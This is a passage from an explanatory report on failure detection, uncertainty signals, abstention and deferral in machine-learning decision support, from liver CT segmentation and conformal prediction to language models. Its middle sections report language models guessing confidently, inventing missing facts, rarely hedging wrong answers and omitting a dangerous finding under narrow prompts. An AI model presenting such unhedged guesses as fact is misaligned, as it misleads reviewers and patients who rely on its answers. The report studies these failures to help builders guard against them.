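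Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on actual failures of a model that outlines the liver on CT scans and was already in use at a cancer centre in Texas. The team chose cut-offs on 400 patients, then tested the detectors on 400 more from the centre's own database and 100 external patients from 69 sites in 7 countries. Three readers graded each test outline, which counted as a failure if a majority judged that it needed major editing before clinical use. There were 13 failures in the internal test set and 5 in the external one.

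Three of the detectors used the model's outputs: MSP, energy, and MSP after rescaling the outputs by a constant ("temperature"). The other three compared the five networks that already made up the model. One measured the ensemble's uncertainty, and another measured the average overlap (Dice score) between pairs of outlines. The team's own method, pairwise surface Dice, measured how much of the outlines' surfaces lay within 2 millimetres of each other.

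| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | External failures caught (of 5) | Acceptable internal outlines flagged | Acceptable external outlines flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 7 | 2 | 20% | 48% |
| Energy | 4 | 0 | 15% | 40% |
| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 4% | 17% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 5 | 37% | 46% |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 5 | 23% | 24% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 5 | 12% | 23% |

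The best detector caught all 18 failures, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that automated failure detection is feasible for this task. But with only 18 failures, a detector that missed 15% in the long run would still catch them all about one time in 20. The study's reported confidence interval is 100% to 100% only because resampling a set with no misses can never produce a miss. In the internal data, the detector also flagged roughly 46 acceptable outlines along with the 13 failures, so about one in five flagged outlines was a real failure.

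The external scans came from different hospitals, more makes of scanner and younger patients, but readers rated their outlines as highly as the internal ones, with averages of 4.49 and 4.47 out of 5. The failures occurred in both groups and came from enlarged left liver lobes, multiple cysts or tumours, and distended stomachs. A detector that perfectly recognised external scans would have flagged 100 external patients to find 5 failures, and would have missed all 13 internal failures.

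This also changes how the "wrong questions" criticism applies to ensembles. Disagreement between networks is an unreliable sign that an input is unlike the training data. But a reviewer deciding whether to redraw an outline mainly needs to know whether the model got it wrong, and here disagreement tracked errors much better than the output scores did. It is unclear how well this transfers to models that return a single risk score. Outlines of a liver can differ in thousands of places, but a risk score is one number, and five networks that have learned the same shortcut may all return 3%.

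## How language models signal that they do not know

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Many organisations now use one for decision support, where it reads a complaint or a referral letter and returns an urgency score, a ranking or a summary.

The detectors in the previous section compare a new input with the training data. This is rarely possible with language models, because developers publish little about what their models were trained on. Even a full list would not help much, because a collection that broad contains something resembling almost any input. A complaint about a new heat pump, for example, is ordinary English on a common subject, but the training data may not include the fault it describes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar prompts among the reasons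 that models produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Builders therefore look for signs of uncertainty in the model's own outputs and internal values.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw output for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. The system then picks one token. Suppose a builder asks the model for a one-word verdict on a complaint, "urgent" or "routine". The model gives 20% to "urgent", 60% to "routine" and the remaining 20% to other tokens, such as "This". Ignoring the other tokens and rescaling gives "urgent" a probability of 20/80, or 25%.

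Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, and a hundred give 0.003%. Taking the geometric average removes the effect of length but can hide the one token that matters. If a summary has 99 tokens at 99% and one token, a drug dose, at 40%, the average is still 98%. Probability is also split among different wordings, so "3 March" and "March 3rd" each get only part of the probability for the same date.

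Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning concludes "routine", the final token is almost certain to be "routine", and that token's probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect a model's probabilities to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it only learns to predict text. They also argue that a finished model that avoids fabricating facts should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because a calibrated imitator of text will guess at facts it could not have learned. Builders therefore can't assume that a finished model keeps its original calibration.

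Some services don't supply the probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) collected 5,620 responses from five models through a cloud service for *Wrong with Confidence*, and the probability fields were empty on every call.

### Stated confidence

The builder can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The reply, such as "90%", is also generated text and may not match the token probabilities, so the builder has to check its calibration on cases with known answers.

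Results from such checks are mixed. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question. They also cite evidence that further training improves its performance, and that larger models give better-calibrated probabilities if prompted the right way.

Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, discuss a system that reads medical studies and drafts treatment recommendations. They want it to report the certainty of the evidence separately from the model's confidence that it has extracted and combined the evidence correctly. A model may have good reason to be very confident that a trial was weak. A reviewer who sees only "low certainty" can't tell whether to distrust the trial or the summary. They also want developers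 to validate the stated confidence, for instance against held-out judgements by guideline panels. Zhang and Fu did not test these proposals.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model has a firm basis for an answer, its repeated answers should agree. Comparing answers this way requires the randomness, because a model that always picks the most likely token will repeat the same answer whether or not it is right.

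Suppose a model reads a tenant's file and answers the question "When did the tenant first report a smell of gas?" ten times. Six answers give 3 March in various wordings, three give 13 March, and in one the model answers that the file gives no date. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of the most common answer, here 60%.

A measure called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, takes all the answers into account. It first groups them by meaning, with a second model judging whether each of two answers implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

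H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 bits, when they all share one meaning, to 3.3 bits, when each has a different meaning. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because counting exact wordings would give 3.3 bits for ten differently worded sentences, even if they all gave the date as 3 March.

Suppose the file gives the date of the complaint as 03/04. The office writes the day first, so the tenant complained on 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March all ten times. Agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, but the answer is wrong by a month. Repeating the question measures how much the model's answers vary, and a model that misreads an unfamiliar convention may make the same mistake every time.

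Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree catches scattered errors more easily than clustered ones, as two examples from Kalai and colleagues show. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which an agreement check would catch. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1. The birthday is an arbitrary fact that the model had not learned, so its guesses scattered. The model counted letters badly, partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and its errors clustered.

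Zhang and Fu suggest comparing different models as well. This helps when their weaknesses differ, but two other chatbots also miscounted the Ds.

An agreement check can require little computation. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested one that compared only two answers per question, on 4,326 factual questions. The model judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors for all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also reduced the number of correct answers, because the first answer in some of the inconsistent pairs was right.

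### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal values, or activations. The builder collects questions the model can answer and questions it can't, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The builder then fits a logistic regression to these activations to separate the two sets. For a new question, the probe estimates the probability that the model's answer will be unreliable. This requires access to the activations, which builders have for models they run themselves but usually not for models behind a commercial service.

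Some evidence suggests that models' activations contain information that their answers leave out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. But treating every doubt in the reasoning as an abstention produced more false alarms, especially with a model trained to keep criticising its own work.

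Lee and Kang's warning about detectors that learn to recognise a dataset also applies to probes, because they too are fitted to examples. A probe fitted on unsolvable arithmetic may not work on a housing file.

### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

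Models' success at abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained about 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often invented missing facts. A system prompt (standing instructions from the builder) that described when to abstain helped models both with and without the extra training.

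The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan actions for robots on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models abstained mostly when the object in the instruction was absent. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again meant less abstention.

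In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question appeared in two versions: one included the right answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both versions also included the option "I abstain from answering". The last column below is an approximation derived from other figures in the paper, which does not report it directly.

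| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Correct when it answered, right answer listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
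| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, because a right answer was available. That seems too harsh for decision support. A model that doesn't know which option is right should abstain, and Astra's 92% suggests that it often abstained for this reason. Terra answered every question and got about half of them wrong.

The second version of the questions, which leaves out the right answer, gave more worrying results. Astra chose a wrong option 26 times in 100, compared with about 3 times in 100 when the right answer was listed. Abstention rose by only 5 points on average across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. A model that sorts complaints into a fixed list of categories has the same problem when a complaint fits none of them, and an "other" option may catch only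 some of these complaints.

No expert checked the Arctic questions, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. Wilcox and colleagues also tried only one prompt, and prompts can matter a great deal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older models on 100 items that all called for abstention. None of the models abstained by default. When instructed to, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. A model that refused every question would also score 100, so the test can't show whether the instruction made the models better at judging when to abstain or just more likely to abstain.

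### Hedges in ordinary answers

Most users see only the wording of an answer, without a probability or an abstention option. Sadi and colleagues asked five open-weight models (whose parameters are public) 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing something essential. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to complete questions, but their wording gave little sign of the increase. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might" 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

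Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, so a reviewer who checked only hedged answers would miss them. This share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The error rates are somewhat inflated because 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models were not given. Raters also had to distinguish hedges from plain statements, and they agreed only moderately on their first attempt.

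Sadi and colleagues write that users rely on the confidence a model expresses, citing a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". If they do, a wrong guess does more harm when the model states it without hedging.

### Whether grading teaches models to guess

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why models guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when it appeared.

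The first part of the paper's argument concerns pretraining. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging whether statements are valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

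The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

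OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the paper, gives results for two of its models on a set of factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average and answering with 80% confidence gains 0.2. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model in the table would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.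 A model that never answered would score 0 and beat both. However, neither model had been told about a penalty, which is why the proposal puts the rule in the question. A builder could also test a model by giving it this instruction with a 75% threshold and checking whether at least 75% of the answers it still gives are right.

The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but not that this grading made current models guess. The experiment in the 2026 paper used finished models, so it is evidence about which methods a developer would adopt, not about what training does. The closest evidence comes from *AbstentionBench*, where Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at successive stages of training. Abstention improved in most situations during the earlier stages, then fell after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits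 the argument. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included too few such questions.

Grading is probably not the only reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes guessing to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference. The Arctic results also suggest that the pressure to guess does not make guessing inevitable, since Astra abstained on 63% of answerable questions and Terra on none, although both come from the same company and face the same leaderboards.

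Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out. They consider it impractical to set penalties that match the real harm of each error, because that harm varies with the application and the user. An organisation that uses a model for one purpose can set such penalties more easily, because it can estimate how much harm a missed case would do.

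According to a 2025 OpenAI page, the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe this guidance as only a vague ranking that puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The guidance doesn't specify how unsure a model should be before it abstains, so a builder who relies on it still has to choose and test a threshold.

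### Findings left out under a narrow task

All of these methods rate the answer a model has given, so they can't detect an important fact that the answer omits. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, June 2026) tested for such omissions with 64 constructed descriptions of scans. Each included a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

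The same model reported the same finding under the broader instruction, so the omissions can't be due to an inability to recognise it. Most of the nodule work-ups were complete and would have scored highly on a test of the requested task alone. Confidence in the work-up could be justified despite the omission, and ten repeated answers could agree because all ten left out the collapsed lung.

Shin also told the models to report only the nodule, and all four omitted the dangerous finding every time. This is less surprising, since they were following instructions. Shin argues that narrow instructions cause the same failure in people, and cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. The work-up request is the more relevant test for builders, because nobody writing it would want the model to leave out a collapsed lung.

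More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. On 24 of the cases, GPT-5 gave only nine usable responses to the work-up request, and all nine left out the dangerous finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as badly. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions, and in 96% even when the prompt said that mentioning it would count as failure.

Output length seems to matter. With a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. With three questions, answers were longer and Haiku's reporting rate recovered to 88%, although the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Shin did not test urgency scores, but a bare number leaves even less room for an unrequested finding than a short answer does.

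Shin's remedy is a second model that reads the original description and the first model's report, and looks for critical omissions. GPT-4o-mini's reports had missed the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and the second model caught it in every case. It also raised an alert on 3 of 24 matched cases that contained no such finding.

The scan descriptions were short texts that stated the dangerous finding outright, so the second model's task was easier than it would be with a long file or a real image. The study's single author used language models as judges and checked only some of their decisions himself. With 24 cases, a checker that missed one omission in ten would still catch all of them about 8% of the time. A builder can repeat the basic comparison on real cases with little effort by running each one under both the narrow prompt and an open one and having a person read the differences.

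## Setting the threshold and deciding what a warning does

An OOD detector only produces a rating. Someone still has to decide what the system does with a flagged case, and a warning message is just one option. In the invented office, 250 of the 300 unfamiliar cases score too low for review, so nobody would read a warning printed beside those scores.

### Five responses to an unfamiliar input

| Response | What the reviewer gets | What happens to a low-scored case |
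| --- | --- | --- |
| Score alone | The number | Nobody looks |
| Score with a warning | The number and a message | Nobody looks, unless the warning also puts the case on the review list |
| Interval or set of answers | A range, or every answer that remains plausible | Depends on which end of the range the system compares with the threshold |
| No score (abstention) | A blank | Depends on where blanks go in the queue |
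| Automatic referral | The case, with or without its score | A person looks |

The builder decides separately whether a reviewer sees a case and what the reviewer sees. For example, a system could refer every flagged case to a reviewer and either show or hide its score.

Showing the score alone takes no extra work and withholds none of the model's output. It makes sense when reviewers examine every case fully, or when the detector is hardly better than chance, as was true of the detectors tested on materials data.

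A warning also leaves the score available, and the score may well be right. The network that outlined prostate scans, for example, did much better on some unfamiliar scans than on others. But the reviewer has to decide how to respond to the warning, and the warning helps only if a reviewer sees the case.

An interval can change which cases get a review if the system compares the interval's upper end with the threshold. A case with a score of 3% and an interval from 1% to 12% would then count as above a 10% threshold. This protects unfamiliar cases only if their intervals are wider, and many methods don't ensure that.

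Withholding a score stops the reviewer from relying on a number that may be meaningless, but it also discards the scores that were right. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania withholds its child-welfare risk score when it has insufficient information. A builder who does the same has to decide where unscored cases go, because if the software sorts cases by score and treats a blank as zero, they will go to the bottom of the list.

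Automatic referral is the only response to a warning that guarantees a person will review a flagged case the model scored low. It also takes the most staff time, because someone reviews every flagged case, including unfamiliar ones that the model scored correctly and familiar ones that the detector flagged by mistake.

Researchers often call abstention "rejection". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model can't recover the relationship between inputs and outcomes, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. A filter placed before the model suits novelty rejection. It works with any model, including one already in use, but it can't take account of where the model makes mistakes. A check placed after the model can use the model's confidence, but is only as reliable as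 that confidence. The model may be very confident when it gives an unfamiliar case a low score, so a system that checks only confidence will tend to let the case through.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow published the standard rule for this decision in 1970. Suppose a case has probability p of needing action, a miss costs M and a review costs R. If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is p × M. If somebody does, the cost is R, assuming that reviewers find everything they look at. A review is therefore worthwhile when

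p × M > R, or equivalently p > R/M

If missing a case that needs action is 100 times as bad as reviewing a case, the office should review any case with more than a 1% chance of needing action. The rule also works backwards, so a person's threshold shows how bad they consider a miss compared with a check. A man who would have a biopsy once his risk of cancer reached 5% is acting as if missing the cancer were 20 times as bad as having the biopsy.

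Many papers use a version that assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong answer and a loss of c to passing the case to a person. The model should then abstain when 1 − max p_k, the probability that its best answer is wrong, is at least c. With two classes and a c of 0.2, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model answers "yes" above 80%, answers "no" below 20% and abstains in between. That is reasonable when both kinds of error are equally bad, but it would be a mistake in the office because a score of 3% would count as an acceptable "no".

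The cost of a review can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule with a separate cost c(x) for each input. An office could then set a lower threshold for a one-page complaint than for a 400-page file.

To apply the rule, the office only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not the exact probability. It would make the same decision about its unfamiliar cases if their risk were 3% instead of 7.2%.

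But p has to be roughly right, and the model's estimate of it is in doubt for unfamiliar inputs. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates contained significant errors. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A builder can do something similar by grouping inputs by familiarity and replacing the model's estimate with the rate of misses observed in each group.

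In the office, this reverses the decision for unfamiliar cases. Among all 9,000 low-scored cases, 0.39% need action, so the average loss from leaving one alone is equivalent to 0.39 reviews, less than the one review needed to check it. A manager with only this pooled figure would skip them all. Among the 250 unfamiliar cases, 7.2% need action, so the average loss is equivalent to 7.2 reviews and the office should check each one.

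### What the warnings cost in the invented office

The office can't act on this directly, because it doesn't know which cases are unfamiliar. Suppose it installs a detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, whatever their scores. Each week the detector flags 240 unfamiliar and 485 familiar cases. About a third of these 725 flags are correct.

The office already reviews some of the flagged cases. Among the low-scored cases, the detector flags about 638, of which 200 are unfamiliar and about 438 are familiar. Reviewing them finds 80% of the 18 unfamiliar misses and 5% of the 17 familiar ones, or about 15 of the 35. That is 42 reviews for each miss found, compared with 257 if the office drew low-scored cases at random.

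If the detector catches only 30% of unfamiliar cases, the office reviews 513 cases and finds about 6 misses, or one for every 82 reviews. The table compares these and some other policies. The last column gives the value of the misses found minus the number of reviews, counting each miss as worth 100 reviews.

| Low-scored cases reviewed | Reviews | Misses found | Reviews per miss found | Net saving |
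| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 9,000 | 35 | 257 | −5,500 |
| 638 at random | 638 | 2.5 | 257 | −390 |
| Flagged (30% caught, 5% false alarms) | 513 | 6 | 82 | +110 |
| Flagged (80% caught, 5% false alarms) | 638 | 15 | 42 | +890 |
| Flagged (60% caught, 1% false alarms) | 238 | 11 | 22 | +860 |
| Exactly the unfamiliar ones | 250 | 18 | 14 | +1,550 |

A detector is worth using if finding one miss justifies more reviews than the detector needs to find it. If finding a miss justified only 50 reviews, the 80% detector would still be worth using, but the 30% detector would not. If it justified 100 reviews, a detector with 5% false alarms would be worth using once it caught about 23% of unfamiliar cases, so even a fairly poor detector can be useful when misses are serious.

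With the 80% detector, 438 of the 638 extra weekly reviews are false alarms on familiar cases, and together they find about one miss. A stricter cut-off might catch 60% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones, as in the fifth row. The office would then save almost as much with well under half the reviews. An office whose reviewers are already busy should probably prefer the stricter cut-off, since 638 more reviews a week would add nearly two-thirds to the present 1,000.

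These figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the detector flags low-scored cases as readily as others, which maximum softmax probability (MSP), for example, does not. The second is that reviewers catch every miss they look at. If they caught only half, the number of reviews per find would double to 84 and 164, and the 30% detector would no longer be worth using. A real office also wouldn't know the 7.2% figure until it had reviewed a sample of low-scored cases.

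### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, regardless of how well the reviewer handles that kind of case. "Learning to defer" also estimates the reviewer's performance. A second model, the router, is trained on past cases to predict whether the person or the first model is likely to do better. It defers to the person when their expected result, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the first model's.

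In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) trained the decision model and the router together, so that the decision model could specialise in cases where people do badly or cost too much. They tested the method on biomedical sentences labelled by five crowd workers, and deducted 0.05 points for each human decision. The people alone earned 235.3 points, the algorithm alone 231.2, and the team 237.5. The team's gain over the people alone is smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure. Letting the router choose which worker to ask raised the team's total to 257.3.

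The router has the same weakness as the model because it also learned from past cases. Gao and colleagues therefore put an OOD detector in front of it and sent flagged cases to people. In one test, the models learned from handwritten digits and then had to read house numbers in street photographs. Simulated people working alone earned 43,066 points, and the algorithm alone earned 6,083. The combined system earned 19,912 without the detector because the router kept sending cases to the algorithm. Adding the detector raised the score to 43,066, the same as the people's.

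It did so by sending every case to a person, after the researchers had tuned the detector on data from the new setting. That is a sensible response to a model that has stopped working, but it is little evidence that the detector can pick out individual unfamiliar cases. The simulation also assumed that people read both kinds of digit equally well. A test on artificial data was more informative. Under the largest shift, adding the detector raised the team's reward from 2,654 to 2,978, compared with 1,821 for the people alone and 2,555 for the algorithm alone. Under the mildest shift, the detector made little difference.

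CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a medical system of this kind that Google researchers published in 2023. It works with a diagnostic model that nobody can modify. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true result, for instance from a biopsy, in each past case. CoDoC estimates how the model's accuracy and the clinician's vary with the score, and smooths these estimates because data on confirmed disease are scarce. It defers to the clinician at the scores where it estimates the clinician is more accurate. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers in between.

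The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two people usually read each mammogram, and a third gives an opinion if necessary. When CoDoC deferred to this procedure, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the process cleared) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%. Sensitivity (the share of cancers found) stayed about the same, and readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificity figures imply about 20%.

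Deferral does not always help. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the two strongest systems, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral rule on the test data itself and allowed it up to ten separate score ranges, but it still barely beat the model alone. A builder can run the same check on past cases before adopting deferral.

CoDoC also worked on a new population, but only with local data. The mammography model did worse on a group of American patients it had not been trained on. After the researchers retrained the deferral rule on cases from that group, combining the model with the radiologists beat either alone. They report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases.

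This helps with drift in a population, but much less with a single unfamiliar input. CoDoC uses only the score, so it can't detect an unfamiliar scan, and it accepts very low scores without review. A builder who wants protection from omission errors has to add a detector that checks the input itself.

All the CoDoC results come from historical records, and the researchers assumed that clinicians and the model read each case independently. A later system for grading liver scarring, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring.

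### Which people get flagged

CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The diagnostic model alone was significantly worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women in this group, so the extra deferrals were appropriate. Other groups could be flagged more often simply because the training data contain few people like them.

Whether a flag harms the person flagged depends on what it leads to. In cancer screening, it may lead to a more careful look. In a fraud office, it may lead to an investigation that people who aren't flagged avoid. A system that abstains may also leave people waiting for a decision. Builders should therefore count flags by group and check what happens to the people flagged.

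A group can also receive too few flags. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Across five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays, abstaining more often raised average accuracy, but it usually helped less for the groups on which the models were already least accurate. In one language task, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In a hair-colour task using photographs, abstaining more often lowered accuracy for the worst group, because the model's most confident answers for that group were the most likely to be wrong.

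One of their datasets shows how this could matter in medicine. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. If the model makes these wrong predictions with high confidence, a confidence threshold won't flag the patients for review.

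Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on the cases where the models did not abstain, and left open whether the rates of abstention were fair. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires group labels, which many organisations lack. The models are now old, though the mechanism does not obviously depend on their age.

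### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Whether reviewers decide better with a set of answers than with a single one is a question for trials with people. What a set can offer mathematically is a guarantee about how often it contains the right answer. Split conformal prediction provides such a guarantee for almost any model, even a poor one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) sets out the procedure, which in a common form has four steps:

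1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each, compute a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be no higher than that value.

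Suppose an office sorts complaints into "routine", "soon" and "urgent". It has held back 19 complaints and wants its sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The position is (19 + 1) × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, each set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A complaint with 70% for "routine", 22% for "soon" and 8% for "urgent" gets the set "routine or soon". One with 95%, 4% and 1% gets only "routine".

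The proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) relies on ranking the new complaint's score together with the other 19. If all 20 complaints come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th-lowest of the original scores, in which case the set contains the right answer.

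That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a formula for the variance of the true coverage across those sets. The standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases and about one point with 999.

The guarantee is also an average over new cases, so it can hold even when the system fails on a small group of them. In the 10,000-case office, only 2% of cases need action. A system that always answered "no action" would be right 98% of the time, above the required 90%, but would miss every case that needed action. A builder can address this by calibrating separately on past cases that needed action.

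The average can also hide poor coverage of unfamiliar cases. If sets contained the right answer for 91.5% of familiar cases and only 40% of unfamiliar ones, overall coverage in the office would still be 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the data.

Distribution shift breaks even the average guarantee. The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The training data don't have to come from the same distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out, so a hospital can use a model from elsewhere if it calibrates on its own patients. But suppose it calibrates on scans from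 an old machine and then buys a new one. If 70% of the new scans have scores at or below the old cut-off, the sets contain the right answer 70% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%.

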